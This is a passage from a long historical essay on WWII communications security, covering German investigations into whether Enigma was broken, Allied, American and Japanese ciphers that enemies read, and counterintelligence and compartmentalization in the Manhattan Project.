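In Buggisch's version, the Poles had read part of the army's Enigma traffic for several years before the war, until a sudden German change stopped them. They could not describe the method or date the change. The Germans had altered both the plugboard and the message procedure since the mid-1930s, so without a date they could not tell which change had stopped the Poles. Pietsch "did not bother to get details of the Polish method", and the army concluded that the problem was in the past. Perhaps the officers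 told him as little as they could, but in any case the army wanted to hear that a change had locked the Poles out.

### The Indian Ocean, March 1944

In February 1944 the Allies sank the supply ship *Charlotte Schliemann* in the Indian Ocean. About a month later they sank its replacement, the *Brake*, while U-532 was still taking on supplies. U-532 had also been the last boat to see the *Schliemann*, and on 12 March its commander radioed, "Presumably provisionings have been systematically compromised." That evening another U-boat surfaced at a meeting place south of Cape Town and found a large oil slick but not the boat it was due to meet.

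American naval codebreakers then tried to see the problem as the Germans would. They counted 48 major U-boat rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944, and the U-boats had reported Allied forces at 21 of them. In the Atlantic this proved little, since the Germans believed Allied patrols were everywhere. The two supply ships were stronger evidence because chance encounters were so unlikely in the southern Indian Ocean.

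Within 48 hours the navy began sending emergency settings, the first called "Maske" ("mask"). Captains derived these settings from the names of crew members whom headquarters identified only by service number, so only the boats involved could read the new meeting place. Headquarters sent eight such settings over the next four weeks, together with a new codeword. As in 1943, the navy was guarding against someone who held captured or betrayed keys.

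In the long investigation that followed, the navy studied the radio messages its own ships had sent near the meeting places, the performance of Allied radar, and the faint signals that U-boats' receivers gave off. It concluded, or at least implied, that the Allies could have found the ships by radio direction finding and analysis alone.

### Why radar, treason and captured keys were plausible

Radar was in fact helping to sink U-boats, because aircraft could use it to find a surfaced submarine in the dark. At his trial in Nuremberg, Dönitz still said that losses had jumped 300 percent once aircraft with radar joined the fight. Direction finding also worked, because U-boats had to transmit to arrange their meetings, and two stations that took bearings on the same transmission could locate the transmitter where the lines crossed.

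The Germans also had real treason to find. In 1942 and 1943 they discovered taps on their teleprinter lines in Paris, and they knew that the Polish underground was sending intelligence out of Warsaw by radio. Captured keys were an equally real danger. German factories built more than 30,000 Enigmas, and the navy designed its procedures assuming that the enemy would capture some. In September 1944 the Russians tried to raise U-250, which had sunk in shallow water with secret papers on board.

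The Allies worked hard to keep these explanations plausible. Ultra was the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers. According to Ratcliff, Bletchley Park often attributed Ultra to an imaginary agent, code-named "Boniface", in German command offices. If that story had leaked, the Germans would have looked for a traitor. Commanders could act on Ultra only if a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a direction-finding bearing, could account for what they knew.

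The way the codebreakers combined messages could have misled even a careful German inquiry. The Allies sank the ship *Schorndorf* with Ultra's help. They had solved none of her few signals, but they had read the orders to two U-boats that were to support her. An investigator who checked only the ship's messages would have found no leak.

The cover story attributed the intelligence to an agent, but commanders tended to distrust spies. Meyer writes that the Allies had to tell them the intelligence came from Enigma before they would use it. This increased the number of people who could give the secret away.

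The Allies also broke their own rules, and did not always arrange a plausible sighting before attacking a rendezvous. During the Indian Ocean alarm, the commander of the US Fourth Fleet sent out an estimate of U-843's position taken from a report based on Ultra. The Germans decrypted his message and asked U-843's captain whether the enemy had seen him. The captain could think only of some Spanish and Portuguese sightings weeks earlier, which could not explain so accurate a position. But he had sent a radio message from that area on 24 March, and a good bearing on it could have produced the estimate. The American codebreakers knew that the estimate had come from reading that message and worried a good deal, but the Germans seem to have again accepted direction finding as the explanation.

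### What German cryptanalysts worked out

While the navy investigated incidents, army mathematicians tried to break Enigma on paper. *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) reproduces their monthly reports, which show that the mathematicians had parts of an attack by 1941.

One method used the most common letter in German, E. The cryptanalyst typed E over and over on an Enigma and wrote down the letters that lit up. He then slid an intercepted message along this strip. At the right place, the two agreed wherever the original text had an E, which was 15 to 20% of the time. At a wrong place, they agreed by chance about 4% of the time. A message of 50 or 60 letters was enough to find the rotor settings this way, provided the cryptanalyst knew the rotor wiring and the plugboard connections. By July 1941 the cryptanalysts could also recover the plugboard connections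 from about 200 letters if they already had the rotor settings. Both methods therefore required them to know one half of the key before they could find the other. At Bletchley Park, Turing's bombe had avoided this difficulty since 1940 by using loops in a crib.

In May 1943 the mathematicians estimated that the chance of Enigma operators sending enough overlapping messages for a simple solution was below 1%, unless one key carried more than 100,000 letters. They also judged that sorting the messages would take too long on any machine they had or were developing. They said they were still examining how the answer would change if the enemy were well ahead in building such machines. In the same month they admitted that none of them had a complete view of the Enigma work already done, because the reports were so hard to follow.

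By the spring of 1944, German assessments of Enigma had become more critical. In March the army's cryptanalysts found that a disloyal operator could reveal the daily key by choosing five message settings according to a prearranged rule, and that German monitors would not notice. In May they reported that an extensive system of machines could reconstruct the army's daily key from four overlapping messages of about 250 letters each. In especially favorable cases, a single long message might be enough. They also called the navy's emergency key completely inadequate.

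A young lieutenant, Hans-Joachim Frowein, carried out the navy's own study. A prisoner told TICOM interrogators that the work had lasted three or four months and produced a theoretical solution. Frowein showed that a codebreaker could recover the key with a crib of 25 letters (Meyer gives 50). The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946) describes the punched-card method he proposed. For a three-rotor machine, the enemy would need a catalogue of 70,000 cards. They could have made the catalogue at the start of the war and used it ever since, because the Germans had never rewired the rotors. The first sorting would take 200 machine-hours and the second 8. Testing one crib would take about 220 machine-hours in all, so ten sorting machines could do it in roughly a day.

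Frowein received a medal. The navy ordered changes to its rotors, but Meyer says they came too late, and the Army Security Agency considered them almost useless. A naval report of July 1944 had conceded that a solution was conceivable with an "extraordinary mechanical outlay". Its writers could imagine a suitable machine but did not think the question important enough to build one. That August the high command's cipher department judged that an enemy with considerable machinery might be able to solve the army's Enigma, but that the four-rotor naval machine would take too long.

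The Germans thus had the theory during the war, but they badly underestimated how much effort the Allies would put into applying it. They also never attacked their own real traffic, which might have shown them how easily stereotyped messages provided cribs. Weierud and Zabell add that Gisbert Hasenjaeger, one of the people assigned to check Enigma, was a wounded soldier who had not yet been to university. He later became a distinguished logician and admitted that he had missed one of the machine's major weaknesses.

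### Improvements that came late

Two changes to the machine could probably have stopped most of the codebreaking. One was a rotor with adjustable notches. The notches determined when a rotor moved its neighbor, and on ordinary Enigma rotors their positions were fixed, so a codebreaker preparing a bombe could make good guesses about how the rotors had moved under a crib. With adjustable notches, he would have had to test many more possibilities. The Army Security Agency thought this rotor would probably have ended daily solutions if the Germans had introduced it in 1943 as planned.

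According to Meyer, the manufacturer was ready to produce the device in February 1943, but officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. The war diary gives a different reason, that they were waiting for test results at the end of May. The following winter, an army engineer explained that replacing every rotor would require rebuilding work, although each machine could get one new rotor fairly soon. The armed forces finally approved the device at security conferences between November 1944 and January 1945. They ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

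The other change was a reflector whose wiring the user could alter. Enigma's manufacturer had suggested it in 1929, but Wilhelm Fenner and his colleagues had rejected it. The air force introduced one late in the war. The existing bombes were useless against messages that used it, so the Americans had to design new machines to test reflector and plugboard settings together. If every service had adopted it, the Allies would have solved too few messages to supply the cribs for the next solutions. But the army mostly thought it too much trouble, and Walter Fricke, by then with the high command's cipher department, believed that "the plugboard was the real safeguard".

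The air force also wasted much of the new reflector's benefit by fitting it for especially important messages and putting the old one back for routine ones. If both kinds of message used the same day's key, Allied codebreakers could find the rotors and plugboard from the routine traffic, which left only the reflector's wiring to work out. The German army's cryptanalysts had studied this problem in 1941 and concluded that they could recover the wiring if they had the daily key and enough messages.

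One late measure did make the codebreakers' work much harder. In the last months of the war the navy gave individual U-boats their own keys, apparently to limit the damage if the enemy captured one boat's documents. Breaking one of these keys was as hard for the Allies as breaking a new month of ordinary naval traffic. They solved only two, in April 1945, and could do so because operators had also sent the same messages in the regular cipher.

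### Tunny

Because the Germans suspected Enigma, they put more trust in another broken cipher. Tunny was the British name for an attachment that enciphered teleprinter messages between major headquarters, for example from Berlin to Paris, Rome and Athens. A teleprinter represents each letter by five electrical impulses, each either plus or minus. Tunny generated a stream of key letters and combined their impulses with those of the message. Two like signs gave a plus and two unlike signs a minus, so the receiving machine could recover the message by combining the enciphered text with the same key.

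Twelve wheels produced the key. Five moved regularly, five moved together at irregular intervals, and two controlled the irregular movement. The codebreakers used statistics to recover the pattern of the regular wheels, removed their effect from the message, and then solved the rest. In May 1943 a section of about 20 people decrypted 1.4 million letters. Late in the war the monthly total approached 10 million.

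Meyer argues that German confidence in Tunny never wavered. Lieutenant General Gimmler, who coordinated cipher security for the armed forces, told officers to send top-secret material by courier or cipher teleprinter. After the British captured a different teleprinter machine, code-named Sturgeon, in North Africa, the Germans banned its use for secret information, although it was much harder to break than Tunny. The Allies did not capture a Tunny machine until after the German surrender. Meyer concludes from this contrast that the Germans judged a cipher mainly by whether they knew the enemy had captured or read it, and much less by skilled analysis.

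He also suspects that someone leaked the Enigma secret but knew nothing about Tunny. That is possible, but the contrast could also have arisen without a leak. Tunny decrypts usually took about a week to produce and concerned strategy, so the Allies rarely used them for the sudden attacks that made U-boat captains suspicious. Probably fewer than 100 people knew what the traffic contained.

The specialists also had some doubts, so "never wavered" slightly overstates their confidence. They found that an early version of the machine was insecure and made its wheels move irregularly, then revised it twice more. Erich Hüttenhain, the high command's leading cryptanalyst, reportedly expected it to stay secure for about two years, but he let people go on using it after that.

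### How much the Germans suspected

Ratcliff describes a German "stubborn belief in Enigma's absolute security", but Meyer thinks that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew that a large Allied organization was attacking Enigma with machines. They divided traffic among so many keys that one captured key would expose little, and in Italy alone they used 11 at once. When the Allies landed in North Africa in late 1942, the German air force's chief signal officer lowered his estimate of Enigma's security from 100 to 80 percent and banned sending operational orders by radio. For the Ardennes offensive of 1944, the German army kept radio silence and sent its orders by courier.

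These precautions are hard to reconcile with blind faith in Enigma. But Meyer also concedes that the Germans never made the simple changes that would have shut the codebreakers out, and infers that they never discovered the truth, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. Many German officers came to believe that the enemy was reading some Enigma messages, but far fewer believed that the enemy was solving the machine day after day, and most of those who did the calculations thought this impractical. The army's cryptanalysts worried about a mathematical attack throughout the war, while their naval colleagues kept returning to captured documents as the explanation.

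The leading army and high command cryptanalysts later uniformly told their interrogators that Enigma was unbreakable, but wartime documents and the accounts of more junior staff show less confidence. The senior men had a reason to call rotor machines unbreakable, because then nobody could blame them for failing to read Typex, the British equivalent.

The Army Security Agency largely accepted their account in 1946 and wrote that not even a hint of the Allied success had reached Germany through agents. The warning of August 1943 contradicts this. Weierud and Zabell point out that the agency's nine-volume study had no volume on the German navy, which might explain why the agency missed the warning the navy had received.

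Much of the evidence is missing, and the army's codebreaking organization scattered before TICOM could collect a full set of its papers. Some of its surviving files were buried at a camp in Austria from the end of the war until 1947. The monthly reports record what the cryptanalysts studied but seldom why. Meyer reads the betrayal study of March 1944 as a sign that the army strongly suspected some of its own cipher clerks, but the entry mentions no suspects, and the study may have been a routine precaution. It is also unclear who the source in Washington was, or how seriously the navy took the report in its promised investigation.

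Former officers defended Enigma for decades. When a Polish book claimed in 1967 that young Poles had solved it, they dismissed the story as "wishful thinking". Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the B-Dienst, argued in 1970 that the Allies could not have read German naval ciphers regularly. He said they would have boasted about it after the war, and that their former specialists had assured him the cipher was safe. He added that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it read. But the Allies sent Ultra in high-grade ciphers that the Germans could not break, which weakens that last argument.

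West Germany had not relied on Enigma in the meantime. Its foreign office chose a much more secure device based on a wartime German design, and from 1947 Hüttenhain ran the unit that became the country's cipher agency. The choice of a new device does not necessarily mean that he doubted Enigma's wartime security, since a machine from the 1920s was out of date by then.

In 1974 the British government admitted that it had read thousands of Enigma messages, and the book *The Ultra Secret* described how it had used them. Ratcliff writes that the book "completely reversed the German position". The wartime cipher experts now accepted that Enigma had been broken. They had continued to believe it was secure despite battlefield losses, an explicit warning and their own colleagues' calculations.

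## British, American and Japanese ciphers read by the enemy, 1940 to 1945

While the German navy was looking for traitors and captured keys, its codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, was reading the cipher that the British and Americans used to direct Atlantic convoys. Italian and German codebreakers were reading an American officer's reports from Cairo, and the Americans were reading the telegrams of Japan's ambassadors. The British, Americans and Japanese therefore made the same mistake as the Germans in trusting broken ciphers. They differed more in the evidence they received and how quickly they acted on it.

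### Naval Cypher No. 3

In the spring of 1940 the B-Dienst was reading as much as 30% of British naval messages, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. New British codebooks set it back that August. It recovered after the British introduced Naval Cypher No. 3 for transatlantic communication in June 1941, and it read this cipher throughout 1942. By December it was reading 80% of the messages.

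The cipher had two layers. A sender looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its number, then disguised that number by adding another from a long printed table. Suppose, in an invented example, that the book gave 4127 for "convoy" and the next number in the table was 3856. Adding digit by digit without carrying, he would transmit 7973. If another sender used the same place in the table to disguise 2590, he would transmit 5346. A codebreaker who subtracted 5346 from 7973 digit by digit, without borrowing, would get 2637, which is also the difference between 4127 and 2590. The subtraction cancels the number from the table, so he could search the codebook for two likely words whose numbers differed by 2637.

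The Germans had copies of the codebook. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, another chapter of the US Navy's wartime history, explains that three messages, and sometimes two, enciphered with the same part of the table were usually enough for a partial reading. A new codebook took the Germans five to seven months of work. The cipher also carried too many messages, and most of them, such as sailing announcements, routes and meeting points for escorts, followed a pattern. The call signs revealed the addressees, which helped the Germans guess the subject.

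U-boat headquarters used the results to tell its submarines where to expect a convoy. The B-Dienst sometimes read an order 10 to 20 hours before the convoy carried it out, but it was often much slower. *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942*, a British list from June 1943, gives delays of 2 to 20 days. A message about American merchant ships took 20 days, too long to arrange an ambush. Even with good information, the U-boats sometimes waited for a convoy that never came, because the Allies were reading Enigma and had sent it another way. The Germans also never had reliable advance warning of a major Allied landing, because the orders for landings went in machine ciphers they could not read.

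On 15 December 1942 the British added precautions that shut the B-Dienst out until February. Soon after it got back in, the Americans became suspicious. On the night of 18 February 1943, U-boat headquarters rearranged several groups of submarines within 30 minutes, and the U-boats then attacked convoy ON 166 very successfully. The Atlantic Section, the US Navy unit that read U-boat messages, now had definite fears about the cipher but could not prove anything. Agents, aircraft or prisoners might have supplied the same information, and the convoys did not keep radio silence.

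Proof that the Germans were reading the cipher came in mid-May, in three messages to U-boats hunting two other convoys. The Atlantic Section got access to the American convoy files, found the Allied dispatches that the Germans had used, and took the evidence to the navy's high command. The Allies replaced the cipher on 10 June, about four weeks after the proof and 16 weeks after the alarm in February. The Germans had read it for roughly 15 months between January 1942 and June 1943, and for part of 1941.

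The British had recorded cases of compromise before May 1943, and some people knew that the cipher was weak. The US Navy's account gives several reasons for the delay:

- The only German messages with identifiable evidence were ones that the Germans had enciphered twice, so that only officers could read them. These were also the hardest for the Allies to solve.
- The Atlantic Section did not receive the most important convoy orders, so it had nothing to compare the German messages with. It even had to fight for daily estimates of convoy positions.
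- British and American communications overlapped so much that nobody seemed to know how often a message had gone out, or in which ciphers.
- Replacing a major cipher was complicated and expensive, and officials were reluctant to order it without proof.

According to the same account, the Allies took no action before May. This is a little harsh if the December precautions were a response to the earlier cases, but they may have been routine.

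The replacement, Naval Cypher No. 5, solved the problem only briefly. Suspicious signs returned in September, and the Atlantic Section proved in October, and again in November, that the Germans were reading the new cipher too. After that the signs stopped. That autumn, the British also noticed from German messages in the Mediterranean that the enemy had read a message in an American Hagelin cipher.

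Reading British messages also gave the Germans clues that Enigma might be compromised. On 27 April 1943 the B-Dienst decrypted an Allied report that placed five U-boats near a refueling area. Weapons and Warfare quotes Dönitz as calling this "disquieting", because no U-boat there had used its radio for several days. Direction finding could not easily explain such a report, but the German navy continued to trust Enigma.

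### The American attaché in Cairo

In the autumn of 1941, shortly before the United States entered the war, an Italian counterintelligence unit opened the military attaché's safe in the American embassy in Rome. The unit photographed the book for the Military Intelligence Code and put it back where it had been. Italy had shared the code with Germany by January 1942 (*The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein*, New Lines Magazine, 2022).

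The most valuable messages in this code came from Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo. British officers told him a great deal, and he reported it to Washington by radio. The British sent most of their important messages home by undersea cable, so Fellers was broadcasting information they had taken care to protect. Wilhelm Flicke, the official historian of the German high command's signal intelligence agency, recalled in *Supplement to the Report on the Decipherment of the Telegrams* (1949) that the messages were easy to pick out because each carried an address such as "MILID WASH".

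The Germans read the first of these messages around December 1941. For months they solved many of them weeks late, because the Americans kept changing the tables that disguised the code. On 26 May 1942, as General Erwin Rommel opened his offensive in Libya, the Germans for the first time solved a message on the day Fellers sent it. In June, Fellers reported a British plan to raid nine airfields in one night. The Germans alerted the airfield crews, and by Flicke's account the raiders succeeded at only one airfield, where the commander had ignored the warning.

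Bletchley Park discovered the leak by reading Enigma. Its leaders worried that the Germans might also be reading British ciphers, so they assigned a 24-year-old analyst, Margaret Storey, to search Axis messages for signs of it. From 24 April she saw reports from a "particularly reliable source" or a "good source" who knew British plans. She thought the source was probably a German agent. On 10 June the codebreakers read a report in which the source called British training "inferior according to American ideas", a comparison that only an American was likely to make.

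The British asked Washington whether the Germans had broken an American code. William Friedman, who headed the US Army's codebreaking service, replied that one suspect message had been sent in the Military Intelligence Code, which the army had since replaced. He blamed "enemy agents". But Fellers was still using the code. The director of Bletchley Park sent Friedman the German text about the airfield raids, which was almost a direct translation of a message from Fellers, and Washington confirmed the leak by 16 June.

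The next day the War Department wrote a radio message ordering Fellers to change codes, but the commercial company that handled its traffic failed to send it for about a week. During that week Fellers reported the fall of Tobruk, a British-held port in Libya, and advised that this was "an opportune time" for Rommel to take the Nile Delta. Rommel's headquarters received the gist, and on 23 June he advanced into Egypt.

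According to New Lines Magazine, the source went silent on 24 or 25 June, whereas Flicke gives 29 June. HistoryNet puts the leak at six months and 11 days. The Allies learned how the Italians had obtained the code only after taking Rome in June 1944, when British agents questioned four former members of the unit.

Flicke offered two explanations for the loss of the source. In June 1942 the Germans had read a telegram from an American diplomat at the Vatican, warning Washington that the Germans could read the attaché's code. Two days before the change, a German radio station had also broadcast a play in which the American attaché in Cairo sent extensive reports to Washington. Both were reasonable guesses, and if Flicke remembered the telegram correctly, the Americans may have had a second warning. But even in 1949 he did not suggest that the British had found the leak by reading Enigma.

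### Japan and PURPLE

PURPLE was the American name for the cipher machine that Japan used for its most secret diplomatic telegrams. American codebreakers had solved it by the autumn of 1940, and in January 1941 they gave the British a replica. The US Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor* (1977) reproduces the telegrams in which the Japanese discussed whether anyone was reading their messages.

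On 3 May 1941 Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, reported that a German official had told him in confidence that German intelligence had established fairly reliably that the Americans were reading the messages of Kichisaburo Nomura, the ambassador in Washington. Oshima thought this plausible, partly because he believed the Germans were also reading Japanese messages. Two days later Tokyo told Nomura it was "almost certain" that the Americans were reading his messages and asked whether he suspected anything. Tokyo sent the question in the PURPLE cipher, according to the label on the NSA (1941) copy, and the Americans translated it the same day.

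The inquiry lasted about two weeks. Nomura answered at once that his staff took the strictest precautions with codes, and he asked for details. On 7 May the foreign minister, Matsuoka (1941), replied, again in PURPLE, that the Germans refused to reveal the basis for their warning. The ministry ordered the embassy to follow new regulations for its cipher machines, and then to let only one official handle the most secret code, without help from the telegraph clerks. The embassy objected that a single recent telegram had taken six men six hours.

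On 20 May Nomura reported that he had discovered the Americans were reading "some of our codes", though he did not know which. He promised to send details of his source by courier. His superiors now had two warnings, but neither identified PURPLE.

The Americans also took the leak seriously. Kramer (1941), a US Navy officer, recorded that the navy objected when an army colonel circulated decrypts in their original form instead of as rewritten memoranda. Naval officers wanted every possible step taken to prevent another leak.

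Japan kept using PURPLE for years. *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?*, a study of the Pearl Harbor attack, reproduces a secret letter of September 1944 from General George Marshall, the US Army chief of staff. Marshall wrote that Oshima's telegrams from Berlin were the main American source of information on Hitler's intentions in Europe, and that they were still in the codes of 1941. After Japan surrendered, its diplomats abroad were still using a system that the Allies could read. The Army Security Agency's *Cryptanalytic Section Japanese Foreign Office* explains that Allied investigators in Japan therefore stayed away from the Foreign Ministry at first, and could examine it only by November 1945.

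The new rules for clerks might have stopped a bribed employee but not a codebreaker with a replica of the machine. The warnings were vague, which partly excuses this response. Japan used several diplomatic codes, and the British and Germans had tried and failed to solve PURPLE, so Japanese officials had reason to suspect a weaker code or a disloyal clerk. Replacing machines in embassies around the world during a war would also have been hard.

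Japan may have lacked the expertise to investigate further. Kazuji Kameyama, who had run the Foreign Ministry's telegram division, wrote in December 1945 that Japanese knowledge of encryption had been badly underdeveloped (*Wartime diplomat deplored Japan's backward encryption tech*, The Japan Times, 2013).

But the Japanese did replace a code when they had evidence of an intrusion. Marshall complained that American intelligence officers had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the army. The search led Japan to change its military attaché code worldwide. The Americans had been reading the old code, and more than a year later they still could not read the new one. The Japanese were right to change the code, though probably because they feared that the intruders had copied it, not because they suspected it was already being read.

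Japanese officials also knew from experience that diplomatic codes could fail. The Japan Times' *U.S. code said cracked in '41* (2001) reports that two scholars found documents in the Foreign Ministry's archives showing that Japan had decoded American diplomatic messages in the months before Pearl Harbor. Until that discovery, 60 years later, historians had generally believed that Washington's precautions had kept those messages safe.

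### The Chicago Tribune

On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the US Navy had known in advance of Japan's plan to attack. It listed Japanese ships and described how the fleet had divided its forces. *Secrecy and Leaks* (Prados, 2017) traces the list to a secret dispatch that Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, had sent on 31 May. Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* reporter, had seen the details while traveling on a navy transport, and his article repeated the dispatch's mistakes.

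The Tribune's information came from the main Japanese naval code, which the Americans called JN-25. President Roosevelt and the navy secretary wanted to prosecute, but a trial would have drawn more attention to the story. When a grand jury met in August, Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the US fleet, refused to let intelligence officers testify, and the jurors declined to indict anyone. Time's contemporary report, *Navy v. Tribune*, pointed out that Japan already knew where its own ships had been, and that the government would not say what secret the newspaper had revealed.

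The FBI investigated whether Japanese diplomats and businessmen, who left the United States on 18 June, could have read about the affair. It found that they had had very little access to news. War History Online's *A Chicago Tribune Reporter Revealed the US Had Cracked Japan’s Naval Code* states that Japan never learned from the story that the Americans had broken its code.

The story probably did less damage than Japan's naval code changes that summer suggest. The history site Station HYPO (2025) says the main code was replaced on the night of 31 May, a week before the article appeared. Another change followed on 14 August, six days after the grand jury made headlines. Back to Normandy suggests a connection but calls it "not proven", and the change is at least as likely to have been routine. By December 1941 the Japanese had already issued three or four sets of keys for the same codebook,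 and the Americans needed until February to read the latest set.

Besides the *Tribune*, a speech in Congress was a public source of clues. In 1944 Marshall wrote to Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, that the recent speech would "clearly suggest" to the Japanese that the Americans were reading their codes. Dewey had also learned the secret and was thinking of using it in his campaign. The Japanese kept using the codes after the speech.

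According to Histclo's *American Country Code Breaking Efforts*, Captain Itaru Tachibana of Japanese naval intelligence said that the navy had no way to connect its defeats with compromised codes, and that the operations staff blamed poor reconnaissance. The site gives no source for the quotation, so it is weak evidence, but the explanation fits what the Japanese did.

### How the defenders found out

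| Cipher | Who read it, and when | How the owner got evidence | What stopped or interrupted the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Cypher No. 3 | Germany, 1941 to June 1943, with a gap | Reading German messages | Replacement |
| Naval Cypher No. 5 | Germany, autumn 1943 | Reading German messages | Unclear |
| American attaché code | Italy and Germany, December 1941 to June 1942 | Reading German messages | Replacement |
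| British army ciphers in North Africa | Germany, dates unclear | Capturing German worksheets | Replacement |
| PURPLE | United States and Britain, 1940 to 1945 | A warning from an ally | Japan's defeat |
| JN-25 | United States, including spring 1942 | Possibly a newspaper story | Routine changes |
| Japanese military attaché code | United States, until about 1943 | A secret search of its offices | Replacement |
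| American diplomatic codes | Japan, 1941 | Documents found in 2001 | Unclear |

The captured worksheets belonged to a German radio intercept unit that British tanks overran in North Africa. Flicke writes that the British learned from them what the Germans could read, and changed codes as a result. Captured records can be the most complete evidence, but only if the captor wants to know what is in them. Meyer recounts that when German cryptanalysts visited their Czech counterparts in Prague in 1938, they learned that the Czechs had been reading one of the German army's hand ciphers. Wilhelm Fenner, who led the German party, had instructions not to question the Czechs in detail.

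None of the owners in the table discovered a compromise by reviewing the cipher itself. Friedman's first check of his own side's codes gave false reassurance. In six cases the evidence came from an enemy's messages or records or from an ally. The *Tribune* story also came from outside the navy's cipher office, but Japan may never have seen it. The clearest exception to this pattern of outside evidence is the search in Portugal, where the Japanese presumably noticed signs of intruders on their own premises, though those signs did not reveal a weakness in the code.

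Internal reviews did find weaknesses, such as those that led the Germans to revise Tunny, and some people on the Allied side understood the faults of Naval Cypher No. 3 before May 1943. But a review could show only that an enemy might be able to read a cipher, and commanders usually needed proof that he was reading it before they would replace it. The British and Americans had a great advantage in finding this proof because they could read German messages that repeated Allied secrets. They found it only because German officers sometimes repeated too much. If the officers had always disguised their source, the Atlantic Section might have kept suspecting that the cipher was broken without ever proving it.

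The table also understates the value of reviews and routine changes. Japan's new naval code interrupted American reading in 1942, whether or not anyone in Tokyo suspected a problem, and Britain's new codebooks of August 1940 set the B-Dienst back for months. Historians have no compromise to record when a review leads to repairs before an enemy has solved the cipher.

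## Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project, 1941 to 1950

The Manhattan Project lost its secrets through people who worked on it rather than through codebreaking. At least seven of them passed information to the Soviet Union, and security officers caught only one of the seven during the war. They did not identify the most damaging spy, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, until 1949.

For most of the war these officers worried more about Germany than about the Soviet Union. In *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), the historian says that the army and the FBI ranked Soviet espionage fourth, behind that of Germany, Japan and Italy. This order was reasonable because the United States was at war with Germany, which had its own atomic program, and the Allies did not yet know how little that program had achieved. In early 1944 the committee overseeing the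 Manhattan Project reported "suspicious indications" but no proven Axis espionage, and historians still know of no German agent who infiltrated the project.

### Compartmentalization in practice

General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center, his rules limited what each employee could know and required people to work in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work.

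The army applied the same idea to buildings and supplies. It divided the blueprints of its plants so that no one person could tell what a plant was for. Suppliers had to make a piece of equipment in one place and assemble it in another. At a plant in Tennessee that separated uranium with giant magnets, officials told workers a plausible but false story about what they were producing.

The main sites were far apart. A written agreement of June 1943 governed what the laboratories in Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. It named the people who could exchange information and listed the permitted subjects, which did not include production reactors, weapons or timetables. For the most sensitive questions, the Los Alamos director or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago and ask in person.

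Clearances were less strict than these rules suggest, because the project was short of scientists. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reports that in February 1942 the navy refused to clear the physicist Arthur Compton because of petitions he had signed. Vannevar Bush, who then directed the research, overruled the navy, arguing that it was safer to have a scientist who might be a risk inside the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation. In July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, although an army investigator had concluded that he "may still be connected with the Communist Party". As far as historians know, Oppenheimer rejected every Soviet approach, while several people with much less alarming files became spies.

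Censors asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of other substances, and the project's staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Security agents worked from eleven branch offices. They posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers to follow suspects, and carried hidden recording devices.

The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports, citing the project's declassified history, that agents handled over 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the leaks were careless talk. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in uranium 235, and agents traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The agents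 were evidently good at noticing careless talk, which spies had every reason to avoid.

### Why Los Alamos was different

Los Alamos, an isolated laboratory in New Mexico, designed the bomb. Groves at first wanted its scientists to be uniformed officers, but he dropped the plan when many of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting objected. Oppenheimer accepted strict controls on contact with the outside in return for free discussion inside the laboratory.

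He had a practical reason. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives surrounding the core compress it until it detonates. The physicists who calculated how the core would behave needed results from the people who shaped the explosives and wired the detonators. A team that knew only its own part might have spent months on a design that another team already knew would fail.

According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer's rules of June 1943 let anyone read a document that would help him work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The rules did not restrict conversation, though they urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists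 but not technicians. The physicist Edward Condon left after about a month, saying that the project's secrecy amounted to working "with three hands tied behind your back".

The army guarded the perimeter closely. A fence nine and a half feet high surrounded the technical area, with an alarm and 159 floodlights, and a second fence enclosed the whole community. From December 1943 censors read all private mail. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Night patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock away. These measures could stop an intruder and probably reduced carelessness, but they were much less useful against a scientist who had permission to read the documents and could remember their contents.

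### What the security officers caught

The project's counterintelligence had successes against the Soviets, beginning at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. By February 1943 the FBI and army agents knew that Communists working there were passing information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the army drafted those it could and gave them harmless jobs where it could watch them.

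Joseph Weinberg, a former student of Oppenheimer's, was one of the Berkeley suspects. He took some notes to the local Communist Party organizer, Steve Nelson, and offered to help the Soviet Union, but the FBI had bugged Nelson's house. In 1944 the chemist Martin Kamen had lunch with a Soviet intelligence officer posing as a diplomat. Kamen later said they had talked about nuclear medicine, which may be true. The army removed him anyway, because its priority was to stop possible losses, and it did not need enough evidence for a trial.

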